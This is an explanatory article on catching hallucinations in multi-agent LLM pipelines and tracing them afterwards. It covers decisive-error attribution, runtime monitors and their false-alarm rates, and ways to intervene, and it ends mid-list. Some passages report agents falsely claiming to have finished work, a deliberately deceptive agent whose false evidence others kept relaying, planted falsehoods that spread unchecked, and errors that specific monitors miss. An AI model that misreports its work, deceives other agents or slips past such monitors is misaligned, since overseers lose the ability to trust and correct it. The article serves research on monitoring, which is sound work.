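# Catching Hallucinations During a Multi-Agent Run and Tracing Their Origin Afterwards

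## The origin of a hallucination and the two times to look for it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text from the text it receives. An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop and can call tools, such as a web search, a calculator or a mail server, to work through a task over several turns. In a multi-agent system, several agents share one task. Each has its own role and instructions, and they hand work to one another as messages. A step is one turn by one agent. A tool result is what a tool sends back, such as the text of a web page. A trajectory is the ordered record of a run, including every agent's messages, actions and tool results. A prefix is the trajectory up to the current step, which is all that exists of the trajectory while the run is under way.

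A hallucination is plausible content that the facts, or the evidence available to the agent, do not support. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim a factuality error if it contradicts the task's external references, which include verified tool outputs, and a faithfulness error if the agent's own context contradicts it or doesn't support it. An agent that accurately passes on another agent's false number therefore makes a factuality error but not a faithfulness error. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) also counts invented tool parameters and an agent's claim to have finished work it never did as hallucinations.

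Hallucinations are hard to locate because they don't cause a crash. A traditional program throws an exception at the point of failure, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently and end in wrong or unsafe output. Someone therefore has to look for the hallucination, either during the run, when there is still time to stop the agents but the outcome is unknown, or afterwards, when the outcome is known but the agents have already acted.

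### One wrong figure in six steps

In this hypothetical example, a user asks a team of agents to work out a company's market share and email it to a client.

| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning agent | Divides up the task and asks for the company's revenue |
| 2 | Search agent | Retrieves the annual report: revenue is 40 million euros |
| 3 | Search agent | Summarises the revenue as 400 million euros |
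| 4 | Analyst | Divides by a market of 1 billion euros and reports a share of 40% (the true share is 4%) |
| 5 | Writer | Drafts an e-mail with the 40% in it |
| 6 | Mail agent | Sends the e-mail |

The origin step, at which the hallucinated content first entered the trajectory, is step 3. Step 2 is sound, since the tool result has the right figure. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agent trajectories with hand-labelled hallucinations, has a category for this kind of error, in which an agent misrepresents its source while summarising it. In a similar real trajectory from the benchmark, an agent matched the labels X, Y and Z to the wrong regions in step 1, the mismatch went into the parameters of a Python call, and the final answer was wrong.

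The first visible symptom comes at step 4, where a reader who knows the industry may find 40% absurdly high without having opened the annual report. When the error becomes visible depends on what the reader compares, since anyone who checks the summary in step 3 against the tool result in step 2 finds the extra zero one step sooner. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which deals with single agents that operate a computer, likewise separates the step where an error shows on the screen from the earlier step to which the agent should return. The run ends with what *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls the final failure symptom, the point where the bad outcome becomes observable, which here is the e-mail. The steps in between are carriers, which pass on the error but did not introduce it.

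The last point at which full repair is possible lies between steps 5 and 6. Until then the error exists only in text that the agents pass around. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate an agent's context, which a system can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, which it can restore only in part. They sort actions into four classes:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the world as it was.
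- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as deleting a file is the inverse of creating it.
- Compensable actions have no inverse, only a remedy.
- Irreversible actions have no remedy at an acceptable price; a settled payment is their example.

Zhai and colleagues class a sent e-mail as compensable because a correction can follow it. But the client may have acted on the e-mail by then, so anyone trying to stop a hallucination does better to treat it as irreversible too, in the wider sense that a later correction cannot undo it.

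### How a claim becomes a premise

The analyst in step 4 correctly divides 400 million by 1 billion to get 40%, but if the search agent forwarded only its summary, the analyst had no text giving the revenue as 40 million. Lin and colleagues list this information asymmetry, in which agents with different roles have access to different material, among the causes of what they call communication hallucinations. Another cause they list is propagation, where one agent shares incorrect information as if it were reliable. An agent can't tell from a message alone whether a figure was copied from an annual report or first appeared in a summary.

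Xie and colleagues describe the decisive moment as adoption. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output logically entails the claim, or if its conclusion or action would no longer hold without the claim in its context. Merely repeating the claim does not count, nor does mentioning it and rejecting it. The second form of adoption is hard to find by searching a record. The analyst may never write "400 million", and by step 5 the draft may contain only "40%", so a text search for the invented revenue finds nothing, although everything in the e-mail depends on it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes how, over a longer run, later steps build on an assumption that nobody verified at step two, until the agent may be working from accumulated inference with no grounding in any verified state.

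When a run has several agents, they can also repeat each other's claims. According to *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), agreement between agents can be mistaken for evidence of correctness, and a local error can grow into a false consensus as more agents endorse an unsupported claim. If the writer and a reviewer both quote the 40%, the record contains three statements of the figure, but they all come from one incorrect source. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports experiments with a deliberately deceptive agent in which honest agents could keep relaying the false evidence even after the deceiver had left. The paper recommends that systems keep first-hand evidence separate from evidence that agents have repeatedly relayed.

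Xie and colleagues measured how far a single claim can spread. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data-source migration in the first agent's instructions, in six widely used multi-agent frameworks, and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six, every agent did, even in some set-ups with an explicit reviewer. The spread depended heavily on where the error was planted. In LangGraph, a framework in which a supervisor distributes work to other agents, a falsehood planted in the supervisor reached 100% of the system, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7%; in CrewAI the figures were 100% and 15.9%. These errors were planted, however, and a notice in an agent's standing instructions plausibly carries more weight than a stray number in another agent's message. The 100% is therefore best read as a demonstration that nothing in these frameworks reliably stops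 a false claim, and it is a poor estimate of how often spontaneous hallucinations spread.

### The decisive error

One way to look for a hallucination's origin is to trace where the content came from. For repair, researchers mostly look for the decisive error instead, a concept that *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined for all kinds of failure in multi-agent systems. A decisive error is a wrong step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. If a run has several such steps, the decisive error is the earliest, and it is identified by the agent and the time at which it acted.

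Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to hallucinations. Write $\tau$ for the trajectory, $y(\tau)$ for the answer it produced and $y^{\text{gt}}$ for the correct answer. Replace step $t$ with its correct counterpart, let the later steps run on from there, and call the resulting trajectory $\tau^{(t)}$. The set of hallucinated steps is then

$$\mathcal{H}(\tau)=\{\,t \mid y(\tau)\neq y^{\text{gt}} \;\wedge\; y(\tau^{(t)})=y^{\text{gt}}\,\}$$

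and the step to find is its earliest member:

$$t^{*}=\arg\min_{t\in\mathcal{H}(\tau)} t$$

In the example, correcting step 3 to 40 million gives a share of 4% and a correct e-mail. The e-mail would also be correct if the analyst went back to the annual report at step 4, or if the writer did so at step 5. If these changes count as corrections, $\mathcal{H}(\tau)=\{3,4,5\}$ and $t^{*}=3$. Steps 4 and 5 arguably have no "correct counterpart", since both agents did their own job properly on a false input. The formula does not settle this, but $t^{*}=3$ either way.

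The two definitions differ in what happens after the correction. Liu and colleagues let the run continue, whereas Zhang, Yin and colleagues also adjust the later actions to ensure correctness. Suppose the writer had separately put the wrong company name in the e-mail. Correcting step 3 saves that run under Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition, because the later steps are assumed to be right, but may well not save it under Liu and colleagues' definition, because the writer writes the e-mail again and could repeat the mistake. Replaying a run reveals such weaknesses.

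The origin step and the decisive error are different things, although they coincide in the example and often will in other runs. If the analyst had spotted the extra zero and reported 4%, and the writer had then typed 14%, the 400 million would still have its origin at step 3, but the decisive error would be step 5. Liao and colleagues, who describe a method for finding decisive errors, also note that the source of a reconstructed chain of errors need not be the decisive one. A deviation can spread, change form and disappear before anything fails.

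### Failure without hallucination, hallucination without failure

A run can fail without a hallucination. If the mail agent lacks permission to send, for example, the client gets nothing even though no agent has made anything up. Liu and colleagues excluded such runs from their benchmark because they considered these failures easy to identify. They removed trajectories that stopped without an answer because of turn limits, token overflows or tool permissions.

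The reverse case, in which an agent corrects a hallucination in time, seems to be common, at least when correcting is the agents' job. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the prompt and all earlier answers and wrote a refined answer. The study tracked individual claims from one answer to the next. Of the transitions it classified, 35.2% corrected the hallucination, 19.4% weakened it, 21.3% left it intact and 7.3% made it worse.

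These figures measure hallucinations across several agents, which is rare in this literature, but they have two limitations. The scores rely on similarity to reference facts and on an LLM judge. Also, in the three-agent chains, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 while the hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, so part of the apparent improvement came from agents removing or weakening true content. These results probably differ from the near-total spread in Xie and colleagues' experiment because an agent asked to improve a text has much more reason to question its claims than an analyst asked to divide one number by another.

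Benchmarks draw this boundary in ways that affect their results. Liu and colleagues label a trajectory as hallucinated only if its final answer is wrong, so a run in which the analyst quietly restores the 40 million counts as clean. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does not treat success alone as proof that every step was sound, because a downstream agent may have recovered from an intermediate error. The choice affects how a monitor is scored. If every successful run counts as sound, an alarm that correctly detects a hallucination at step 3 is scored as a false alarm when the run later recovers.

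### Two tasks on the same trajectory

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe both ways of looking, again for failures in general rather than hallucinations alone. Let $\tau=(t_1,\dots,t_N)$ be a trajectory with steps numbered from 1, as in the example, where each $t_i$ records the agent's role, its action and the resulting content. Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the set of agents, and let $\Omega(\tau)$ be 1 if the completed run succeeded and 0 if it failed.

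Post-hoc attribution takes a complete trajectory with $\Omega(\tau)=0$ and returns one step and one agent:

$$f_{\text{post}}(\tau)=(\hat{k},\hat{a})\in\{1,\dots,N\}\times\mathcal{N}$$

A monitor, which they call an online auditor, takes the prefix $\tau_{1:k}$ after each step $k$ and returns either "continue" or an alarm:

$$f_{\text{online}}(\tau_{1:k})\in\{\text{continue}\}\;\cup\;\bigl(\{\text{alarm}\}\times\{1,\dots,k\}\times\mathcal{N}\bigr)$$

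| | Monitor | Post-hoc attribution |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | The prefix only, without later steps or the outcome | The whole trajectory, and the fact that the run failed |
| How often it answers | After every step, so up to $N$ times | Once |
| What it can still change | The steps that have not yet happened | Nothing in the finished run; later runs and remedies |

An alarm identifies a step and an agent, and the step can be earlier than the one that triggered the alarm. For example, a monitor that misses the extra zero at step 3 but reacts to the 40% at step 4 can still point back to step 3 and the search agent. Because the monitor gives an answer after every step, it has six chances to raise a false alarm in a six-step run with no hallucination.

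Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call it ill-posed to monitor a run by applying an attribution method to every prefix, because attribution methods assume the run has failed. A monitor must be able to report that nothing has gone wrong yet. Given only steps 1 and 2 of the example, a method that must name a faulty step will name one of them, even though neither is at fault.

In this formulation the monitor reads a step after the agent has taken it, so an alarm at step $k$ allows intervention before step $k+1$. The last useful verdict in the example is therefore at step 5, because by the time the monitor reads step 6 the e-mail has been sent. Intervening earlier also leaves less to clear away. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second, fourth and sixth message step of a run, 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of erroneous context had accumulated. That amount would be expected to grow with time, and it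 doesn't show how often the late corrections worked.

Attribution after step 6 comes too late to stop the client from receiving an e-mail with the wrong market share, but it can use the client's complaint and the whole trajectory to look for the cause. It can trace the error to the search agent at step 3. Whoever runs the pipeline can then send a correction and make the search agent quote figures verbatim from its source next time.

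## Detecting a hallucination while the pipeline runs

A monitor can find an unsupported claim only if it has something to compare the claim with. In the revenue example, suppose a monitor receives only the search agent's message from step 3, which puts the company's revenue at 400 million euros. If the annual report had listed 400 million, the agent could have sent the same message and been right. The monitor must return the same verdict in both cases, so it either misses the extra zero or raises a false alarm when the revenue really is 400 million. A larger or better-trained monitor has the same problem. A monitor that also receives the passage from step 2 only has to compare two numbers.

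Reading the whole prefix is enough if the trajectory records tool results, but not if it records only the messages that agents send each other. Without the passage, a monitor has to wait until step 4, where it can catch the error only because the 40% share is implausible. If the search agent had written 44 million instead of 40, the share would have been 4.4%, and nothing in the later steps would have looked odd.

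Checking the agents' reasoning for consistency doesn't replace checking the source either. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prompt an off-the-shelf LLM with a list of nine kinds of reasoning error and use it to check another model's reasoning after every step. The checker can halt the other model, and they report that it located the faulty step in up to 87% of cases. They study a single model's reasoning, some of it under attack, and the checker judges whether each step fits the question and the earlier steps. The analyst's division in step 4 passes that test, since 400 million is 40% of 1 billion.

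A monitor with access to a model's token probabilities or activations (the internal values it computes for each token) might detect an error that the wording of a message doesn't reveal, because the model may have been less certain of a figure it misread than of one it copied correctly. Closed commercial interfaces don't give users access to activations.

### How often a monitor runs and what it predicts

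A monitor can check the output after every token or after every step. The analyst receives the search agent's summary only once it is complete, so a check between steps 3 and 4 is early enough to keep the false figure from reaching the analyst. Checking after every token can stop the summary mid-sentence, but it gives the monitor many more chances to be wrong.

Monitors differ in what they are built to detect or predict. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained AgentForesight-7B to name the decisive error. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether the run will soon end in failure. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) looks for departures from a system's normal behaviour. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) looks for the first hallucinated token in a text.

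| Monitor | Reads | Predicts | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | The whole prefix, after each step | Whether the decisive error has happened, at which step and by which agent | Teams of agents, all kinds of failure |
| PrefixGuard | A structured record of each step | Whether the run will fail within a set number of steps | Agents with tools, all kinds of failure |
| LumiMAS | Durations, token counts and the meaning of outputs | Nothing directly; it measures how unusual the log is | Teams of agents, several failures including hallucination |
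| Itkin's detector | 33 features of each token | Whether the token belongs to a hallucination | Text by single models, hallucinations only |

### Training on both sides of the error

To train AgentForesight-7B, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues built AFTRAJ-2K, a collection of trajectories from teams of agents. It contains 1,158 trajectories that were sound at every step and 1,114 failed ones with a known decisive error, with an average of 11.5 turns per trajectory. The tasks were coding, mathematics and a third group, called agentic, which included questions that require a web search. A sound trajectory had to end in the right answer and contain no failed tool call, and an LLM judge, GPT-5.4, had to find that every turn kept to its sub-goal.

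The failed runs came from two sources. For the first, the researchers took a sound run, picked a step and generated a faulty version of it, such as one with a calculation slip or a skipped check. They kept the result only if the run then failed, so they knew where the error was. This method supplied all 247 failed coding runs and 333 of the 397 failed mathematics runs. The second source was runs that failed on their own, which made up most of the agentic failures (322 of 470). For these, five calls to GPT-5.4 proposed a decisive step, and three more calls checked whether the error was real, substantial, decisive and the earliest. A proposal needed two of the three checks to confirm all four points. The procedure does not include rerunning the agents with the step corrected, so the label is a model's opinion about what would have happened.

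Training then has two stages. The first uses two prefixes of every failed run, one that stops just before the decisive error and one that includes it. The revenue run would give:

- $\tau_{1:2}$, for which the right verdict is "continue";
- $\tau_{1:3}$, for which the right verdict is an alarm that names step 3 and the search agent.

The two inputs differ by one turn and require opposite answers, so the model has to learn what about that turn makes the difference. The researchers sampled verdicts from the untrained model, sorted them into right and wrong ones, and minimised

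$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v^*\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v^*\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

once for the prefixes before the error and once for those that include it. Here $x$ is the prefix, $v^*$ the right verdict and $v$ a wrong one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls as the right verdict gains probability, relative to the original model, and the wrong verdict loses it.

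The second stage rewards precision. The model gives eight verdicts on the same prefix, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. A correct "continue" earns 1. An alarm on a sound prefix, or a "continue" on a faulty one, costs 1. A justified alarm earns

$$w_s\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat{k}-k^*)^2}{2\sigma_{\text{step}}^2}\right)+w_a\,r_{\text{agent}},\qquad w_s+w_a=1$$

where $\hat{k}$ is the step it names, $k^*$ the labelled step and $r_{\text{agent}}$ a score for naming the right agent. An alarm that blames step 4 for an error at step 3 therefore still earns something: if $\sigma_{\text{step}}$ were 1, the step part would be worth 0.61 instead of 1. Badly formatted verdicts incur a penalty.

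Both stages improve the study's main score, Exact-F1. The untrained model scored 21.1, the first stage alone 35.6, the second alone 50.4, and the two together 66.4. On the agentic tasks, the second stage alone scored 19.0, lower than the first alone at 31.6, and the two together scored 48.7.

### What AgentForesight-7B gains

AgentForesight-7B had an Exact-F1 of 66.4, against 46.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best proprietary model in the comparison. Exact-F1 is the harmonic mean of step accuracy and the share of alarms that name the right step. Step accuracy was 59.5% for AgentForesight-7B and 54.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their false alarm rates were much further apart, at 2.4% and 43.2%.

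The study's appendix counts only alarms on failed runs in the second share, which would make Exact-F1 blind to false alarms on sound runs. The published numbers don't fit that definition. Under it, the second share could never be lower than step accuracy, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's Exact-F1 could not be below 54.0. They do fit if every alarm counts, including those on sound runs. The test set had 169 sound and 163 failed runs, and these counts, worked out from the published percentages, reproduce both scores:

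| | AgentForesight-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs, right step named | 97 | 88 |
| Failed runs, wrong step named | 28 | 54 |
| Failed runs, no alarm | 38 | 21 |
| Sound runs with an alarm | 4 | 73 |

The 28 matches the number of misplaced alarms that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report, 21 of which were off by a single step. By these counts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised an alarm on more of the failed runs than the trained model did, 142 against 125. So training mostly reduced false alarms on sound runs, and it somewhat improved the placement of alarms on failed ones.

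The comparison also favours the trained model because the held-out runs come from the same frameworks, underlying agent model and error-injection process as the training runs, whereas the proprietary models had only a prompt. AgentForesight-7B scored 77.4 on mathematics and 78.9 on coding, where most errors were injected. It scored 48.7 on the agentic tasks, where most errors were natural and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within seven points of it. The researchers suggest that errors in web research may be harder to locate, but the monitor may also have learned to recognise injected turns.

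The agentic tasks are the closest in this dataset to the revenue example. In one of them, a search agent returned the town of Horwich when the correct answer was Bolton, and the manager agent accepted it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised no alarm, and Gemini-3-Flash attributed the error to the manager's earlier plan. AgentForesight-7B correctly attributed it to the search agent, but placed it at step 5, while the study's text places it at step 3.

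Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested the monitor on Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs built by other researchers. They report a step accuracy of 57.7%, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. I put little weight on this gap because the monitors' percentages can't have the same denominator.

In a benchmark with fewer than 300 runs, a score of 57.69% requires the number of runs to be a multiple of 26, while Gemini-3-Flash's 32.56% requires a multiple of 43. No number below 300 is a multiple of both, so the two scores must be based on different numbers of runs. Most likely, the study scored each monitor only on the runs where it raised an alarm, which favours monitors that rarely raise one. Who&When also contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to measure a false alarm rate.

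AgentDebug-7B read each finished trajectory in full and had an Exact-F1 of only 9.6, but this is weak evidence against hindsight. It used the same 7-billion-parameter model that AgentForesight-7B started from, with a prompt instead of the two stages of training. It also had to decide whether each run had failed, which is normally already known in post-hoc attribution. A reader of the whole trajectory also has every prefix and can ignore the later steps, so the low score reflects how badly this model used the extra text. The untrained model scored higher on successive prefixes, with 21.1, which may mean that a small model handles many short questions better than one long one. Measuring the value of hindsight would require training the same model on the same labels twice, once with prefixes and once with whole trajectories.

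### Predicting that the run will fail

PrefixGuard needs no labelled steps. Huang and colleagues start from runs with a final verdict of success or failure and derive a target for each prefix from it. For a run of $N$ steps and a warning horizon of $H$ steps, the target after step $k$ is

$$p_k^H=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \Omega(\tau)=0 \text{ and } N-k\le H\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

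The revenue run has six steps and fails. With $H=1$, only the prefixes that end at steps 5 and 6 have a target of 1. The prefix that ends at step 3 has a target of 0, although it already contains the false figure. With $H=\infty$, every prefix has a target of 1, including the first two, where nothing has gone wrong yet. A perfect PrefixGuard monitor would therefore predict the failure without identifying the step that caused it.

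During a run, the monitor works as follows:

1. A parser turns the latest step into a record with fields such as tool, arguments, result and status. An LLM drafted the parser before training, and the monitor makes no LLM calls after that.
2. A fixed formula converts the words of the record into numbers, with more weight on rarer words.
3. A small network sorts the step into one of 16 or 32 event types, which it learned during training.
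4. A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the events so far, updates its estimate of the risk.
5. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the risk reaches a threshold.

Huang and colleagues build a small state machine from the same events so that a person can retrace the run. In one phone-support task, the agent repeated its repairs without changing the phone's network mode, and the alarm came at step 13 of 20. Another agent had started the same way but checked the network mode and succeeded.

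The choice of $H$ trades coverage of failed runs against the time left after an alarm. On $\tau^2$-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, a three-step horizon caught 99.7% of failed runs, with 16.5% of the run left on average. An unlimited horizon lowered coverage to 87.8% but left 55.3% of the run. On WebArena, where agents use websites, a three-step horizon caught 51.4% of failed runs and left only 3.5% of the run, about a third of a step. Coverage alone can be misleading, because a simple anomaly detector caught every failed run on three of the four benchmarks but left only 4% to 8% of the run.

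These benchmarks don't test teams of agents, and they include failures of every kind. Every task in the test data also occurs in the training data, so the monitor may have partly learned which tasks agents tend to fail. Huang and colleagues have not tested it on new tasks. PrefixGuard suits failures that change the pattern of a run, such as repeated repairs. It would probably miss an extra zero in an otherwise normal summary, because the pattern would stay the same.

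### Looking for unusual behaviour

LumiMAS, by Solomon and colleagues, is a monitor for multi-agent systems that needs neither labelled steps nor a list of possible errors. It logs a fixed set of events: when the application and each agent start and finish, every LLM call and every tool use. From this log it derives a sequence of operational features for each agent's turn, such as duration, token count and number of tool calls, and a sequence of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each LLM output.

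Each sequence goes to its own autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder that has learned the system's normal patterns rebuilds normal logs well and unusual ones badly, so the alarm signal is the reconstruction error, $d(X',X)$, the distance between the input $X$ and the rebuilt version $X'$. A third autoencoder takes the compressed forms of both sequences to detect mismatches between what agents write and how they behave.

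When LumiMAS's lightweight monitor raises an alarm, two LLM agents examine the log. One assigns the anomaly to a category, and can discard false alarms by labeling them "benign". The other looks for the first agent that introduced the problem.

Solomon and colleagues tested LumiMAS on seven applications, one of which they built to show the effects of a hallucination. It is therefore one of the few monitors aimed at hallucinations in multi-agent systems. Whether it can notice a hallucination depends on the traces the hallucination leaves. In the revenue example, if the search agent had invented the figure without opening the annual report, the log would lack a tool call that normally appears. But the agent opened the report, took the usual time and wrote a sentence whose embedding is probably almost the same with 400 as with 40. Solomon and colleagues say that the design does not explicitly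 model failures of output checking.

An agent's duration and token count are final only when the agent has finished, and the reconstruction error covers the whole sequence taken from a log. To raise an alarm before step 6, the pipeline has to compute the error on an unfinished log and compare it with the errors for normal unfinished logs.

### Alarms inside a message

Token-level monitors borrow from a branch of statistics called sequential change detection, which asks how quickly an observer can notice that a stream of data has changed. Itkin applies it to the onset of a hallucination, the first hallucinated token in a text. The detector measures the features of each token and asks how many times likelier they are for a hallucinated token than for a faithful one. The natural logarithm of that ratio is the evidence $e_t$ from token $t$. A classic method called CUSUM, short for cumulative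 sum, keeps a running total $C_t$ of the evidence and never lets it fall below zero:

$$C_t=\max(C_{t-1}+e_t,\;0)$$

The method raises an alarm when the running total $C_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. A token that looks more hallucinated than faithful adds to the total, and one that looks more faithful subtracts from it. The total can't fall below zero, which keeps a long faithful passage from pushing it so low that a later hallucination is missed. If four tokens contribute −0.5, 1.2, −0.3 and 1.6, the total runs 0, 1.2, 0.9, 2.5. With $h=2$, the alarm comes at the fourth token, although no single token contributed as much as 2.

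A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Gary Lorden proved that the average delay is at least about $\ln\gamma/D$, where $\gamma$ is the average number of faithful tokens between false alarms and $D$ measures how much evidence each hallucinated token provides. Itkin estimates $D$ at 3.5. For one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum average delay is therefore $4.6/3.5$, or about 1.3 tokens.

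Real detectors are far slower. Itkin tested several on RAGTruth, a collection of texts with hand-labelled hallucinations, with the same limit on false alarms. A recurrent network with a CUSUM total took 11.5 tokens on average to flag a hallucination but caught only 24% of the onsets. A classifier that judged each token separately took 17.9 tokens and caught 40%. When Itkin counted each miss as the largest possible delay, the average rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Accumulating evidence helped less than the theory might suggest. The recurrent detector beat a simple linear one by 19 tokens, but accumulation accounted for only 4.5 of those, and most of the rest came from better scores for individual tokens.

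Hallucinations are hard to detect partly because they soon look normal. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) reports an AUROC of nearly 0.8 for the first token of a hallucinated passage and only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Once a model has written "400", "million euros" follows naturally. The analyst's calculation follows from the summary in much the same way, so a hallucination that a monitor misses at its origin may be harder to detect later.

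The hallucinated passages in RAGTruth last about 11 tokens on average, so an alarm 11.5 tokens after the onset often comes after the passage has ended. That is too late for someone reading the text as it appears, but it can be early enough in a pipeline that holds back each message until the monitor has checked it, because the next agent has not read the message yet.

### Detection and early warning

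*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori et al., 2026) separates three tasks that a single accuracy score can mix up: classifying a finished response, detecting an error that has begun, and warning before it begins. The paper studies endless repetition in single models, not hallucinations. A rule that raised an alarm only when a response hit the length limit had an AUROC of about 0.999, because almost every response that ran that long was stuck in a loop. The rule could not give early warning, since the loop had already used up all the available tokens when the alarm was raised.

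The better monitors were probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. On the model Apertus, 66% to 72% of the probes' first alarms came before the loop began. On Mistral, the probes caught 99% of the loops, but only 26% to 39% of their first alarms came before the loop began. The probes on both models would look excellent if they were scored on detection alone.

By this standard, AgentForesight-7B detects errors but does not warn of them beforehand, even though its title refers to early failure prediction. Its training rewards "continue" on the prefix just before the decisive error and penalises an alarm there. Its alarms are early only relative to the end of the run. PrefixGuard can raise an alarm before the first error, but Huang and colleagues measure how far the alarm comes before the end of the run, so their figures don't show how often it precedes the error.

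In a pipeline, the more useful deadline for detecting a hallucination is usually the next action that matters. An alarm at step 3 of the revenue run comes after the error, so it isn't a warning in De Negri and colleagues' sense, but it leaves time to correct the summary before the analyst uses it. A benchmark may also count an alarm at step 6 as a successful detection, even though the e-mail has already gone out.

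### How false alarms add up

A monitor that is rarely wrong at any one step can still interrupt many sound runs. If it raises a false alarm with probability $q$ at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a sound run of $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q=0.02$ and $n=20$, this is $1-0.98^{20}\approx 0.33$. A 2% error rate per step interrupts a third of all sound runs.

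| False alarms per step | 6 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 18.2% |
| 2% | 11.4% | 33.2% | 55.4% |
| 5% | 26.5% | 64.2% | 87.1% |

By the same formula, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's false alarm rate of 43.2% over an average run of 11.5 turns corresponds to an error rate of just under 5% per step, and AgentForesight-7B's 2.4% corresponds to about 0.2%. Detectors that check every token need an even lower error rate. Itkin points out that a text of about 120 tokens offers about 120 chances for a false alarm, so a false alarm rate of 1% per text requires roughly one false alarm per 10,000 tokens. At the rate allowed in Itkin's main comparison, one per 100 tokens, about 70% of faithful texts of that length would contain at least one false alarm if tokens were independent.

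False alarms at different steps of a run aren't independent, because each prefix contains all the earlier ones. An odd but correct figure at step 2 is still there at steps 3, 4 and 5 and can trigger the monitor each time, so false alarms bunch together in a few runs. Suppose 10% of sound runs contain something odd that gives a 20% chance of a false alarm at each step, while the other 90% never cause one. The average is still 2% per step, but only about 10% of sound 20-step runs are interrupted, compared with 33% if false alarms were independent. A 2% per-step rate is consistent with interrupting anywhere from 2% of these runs, if a false alarm at one step always meant a false alarm at all of them, to 40%, if no run ever had more than one.

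When false alarms bunch together, they interrupt fewer runs, but the interruptions are less fair. If a company really has 40% of its market, every question about it would set off the monitor. Dismissing the alarm and letting the run continue may not help, because the figure that caused it stays in the prefix. Error rates can also change during a run. De Negri and colleagues found that their probes flagged more tokens in healthy responses as the responses got longer.

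Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting PrefixGuard's threshold on whole runs. They take successful runs that they did not use for training, note the highest risk score in each, and set the threshold so that about 10% of these scores exceed it. The scores within a run can depend on each other in any way, but future runs must resemble the ones used to set the threshold. On $\tau^2$-Bench, the actual false alarm rate was between 10.8% and 13.1%.

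The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often runs fail. Nearly half the runs in the AgentForesight test had failed. If only one run in ten failed, and each model kept the same alarm rates on failed and sound runs, AgentForesight-7B would raise about 77 justified alarms and 21 false ones per 1,000 runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would raise about 87 justified alarms and 389 false ones, so more than four out of five of its alarms would interrupt a sound run.

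## Deciding whether and how to intervene after an alarm

After an alarm at step 3 of the revenue run, the person or program in charge of the pipeline has to decide whether and how to intervene before the analyst reads the summary. An intervention can rescue a failing run, but it can also ruin one that would have succeeded. Agents also sometimes correct their own errors a step or two later, so doing nothing is one of the options.

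### What each response can repair

| Response | What it can repair | Its limits in the revenue run |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the run | Nothing, but the error goes no further | The client gets no e-mail at all |
| Block or replace an action | One harmful or badly formed action | Blocking the e-mail leaves the 40% in the draft |
| Retrieve again | Missing, outdated or irrelevant evidence | The annual report was right the first time |
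| Send corrective text | A misreading or a skipped check, if the agent accepts the correction | A vague warning doesn't identify the wrong figure |
| Roll back | Everything since the restored step, except actions that nobody can undo | A rollback to the end of step 3 keeps the 400 million |
| Cut an agent out | Later errors by that agent | Without the search agent, nobody supplies the revenue |
| Ask a person | Whatever the person can check in time | The person needs the annual report as well as the draft |

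A system can combine these responses. Rolling back to the end of step 2 lets the search agent try again, and a short instruction to copy the figure from the report makes the agent less likely to repeat the error.

The best response to an alarm depends on what went wrong. In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, Sakib and Das (2026) suggest rewriting the query after a failed retrieval, comparing agents when they disagree, constraining the answer when the evidence is weak, and asking the user a question when the request is ambiguous. They did not test these pairings.

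The extra zero fits none of these cases, since the retrieval worked, the evidence was strong, the request was clear and no agent disagreed. Other hallucinations need responses of their own:

- If an agent misreads a source, it should go back to the source and quote the figure.
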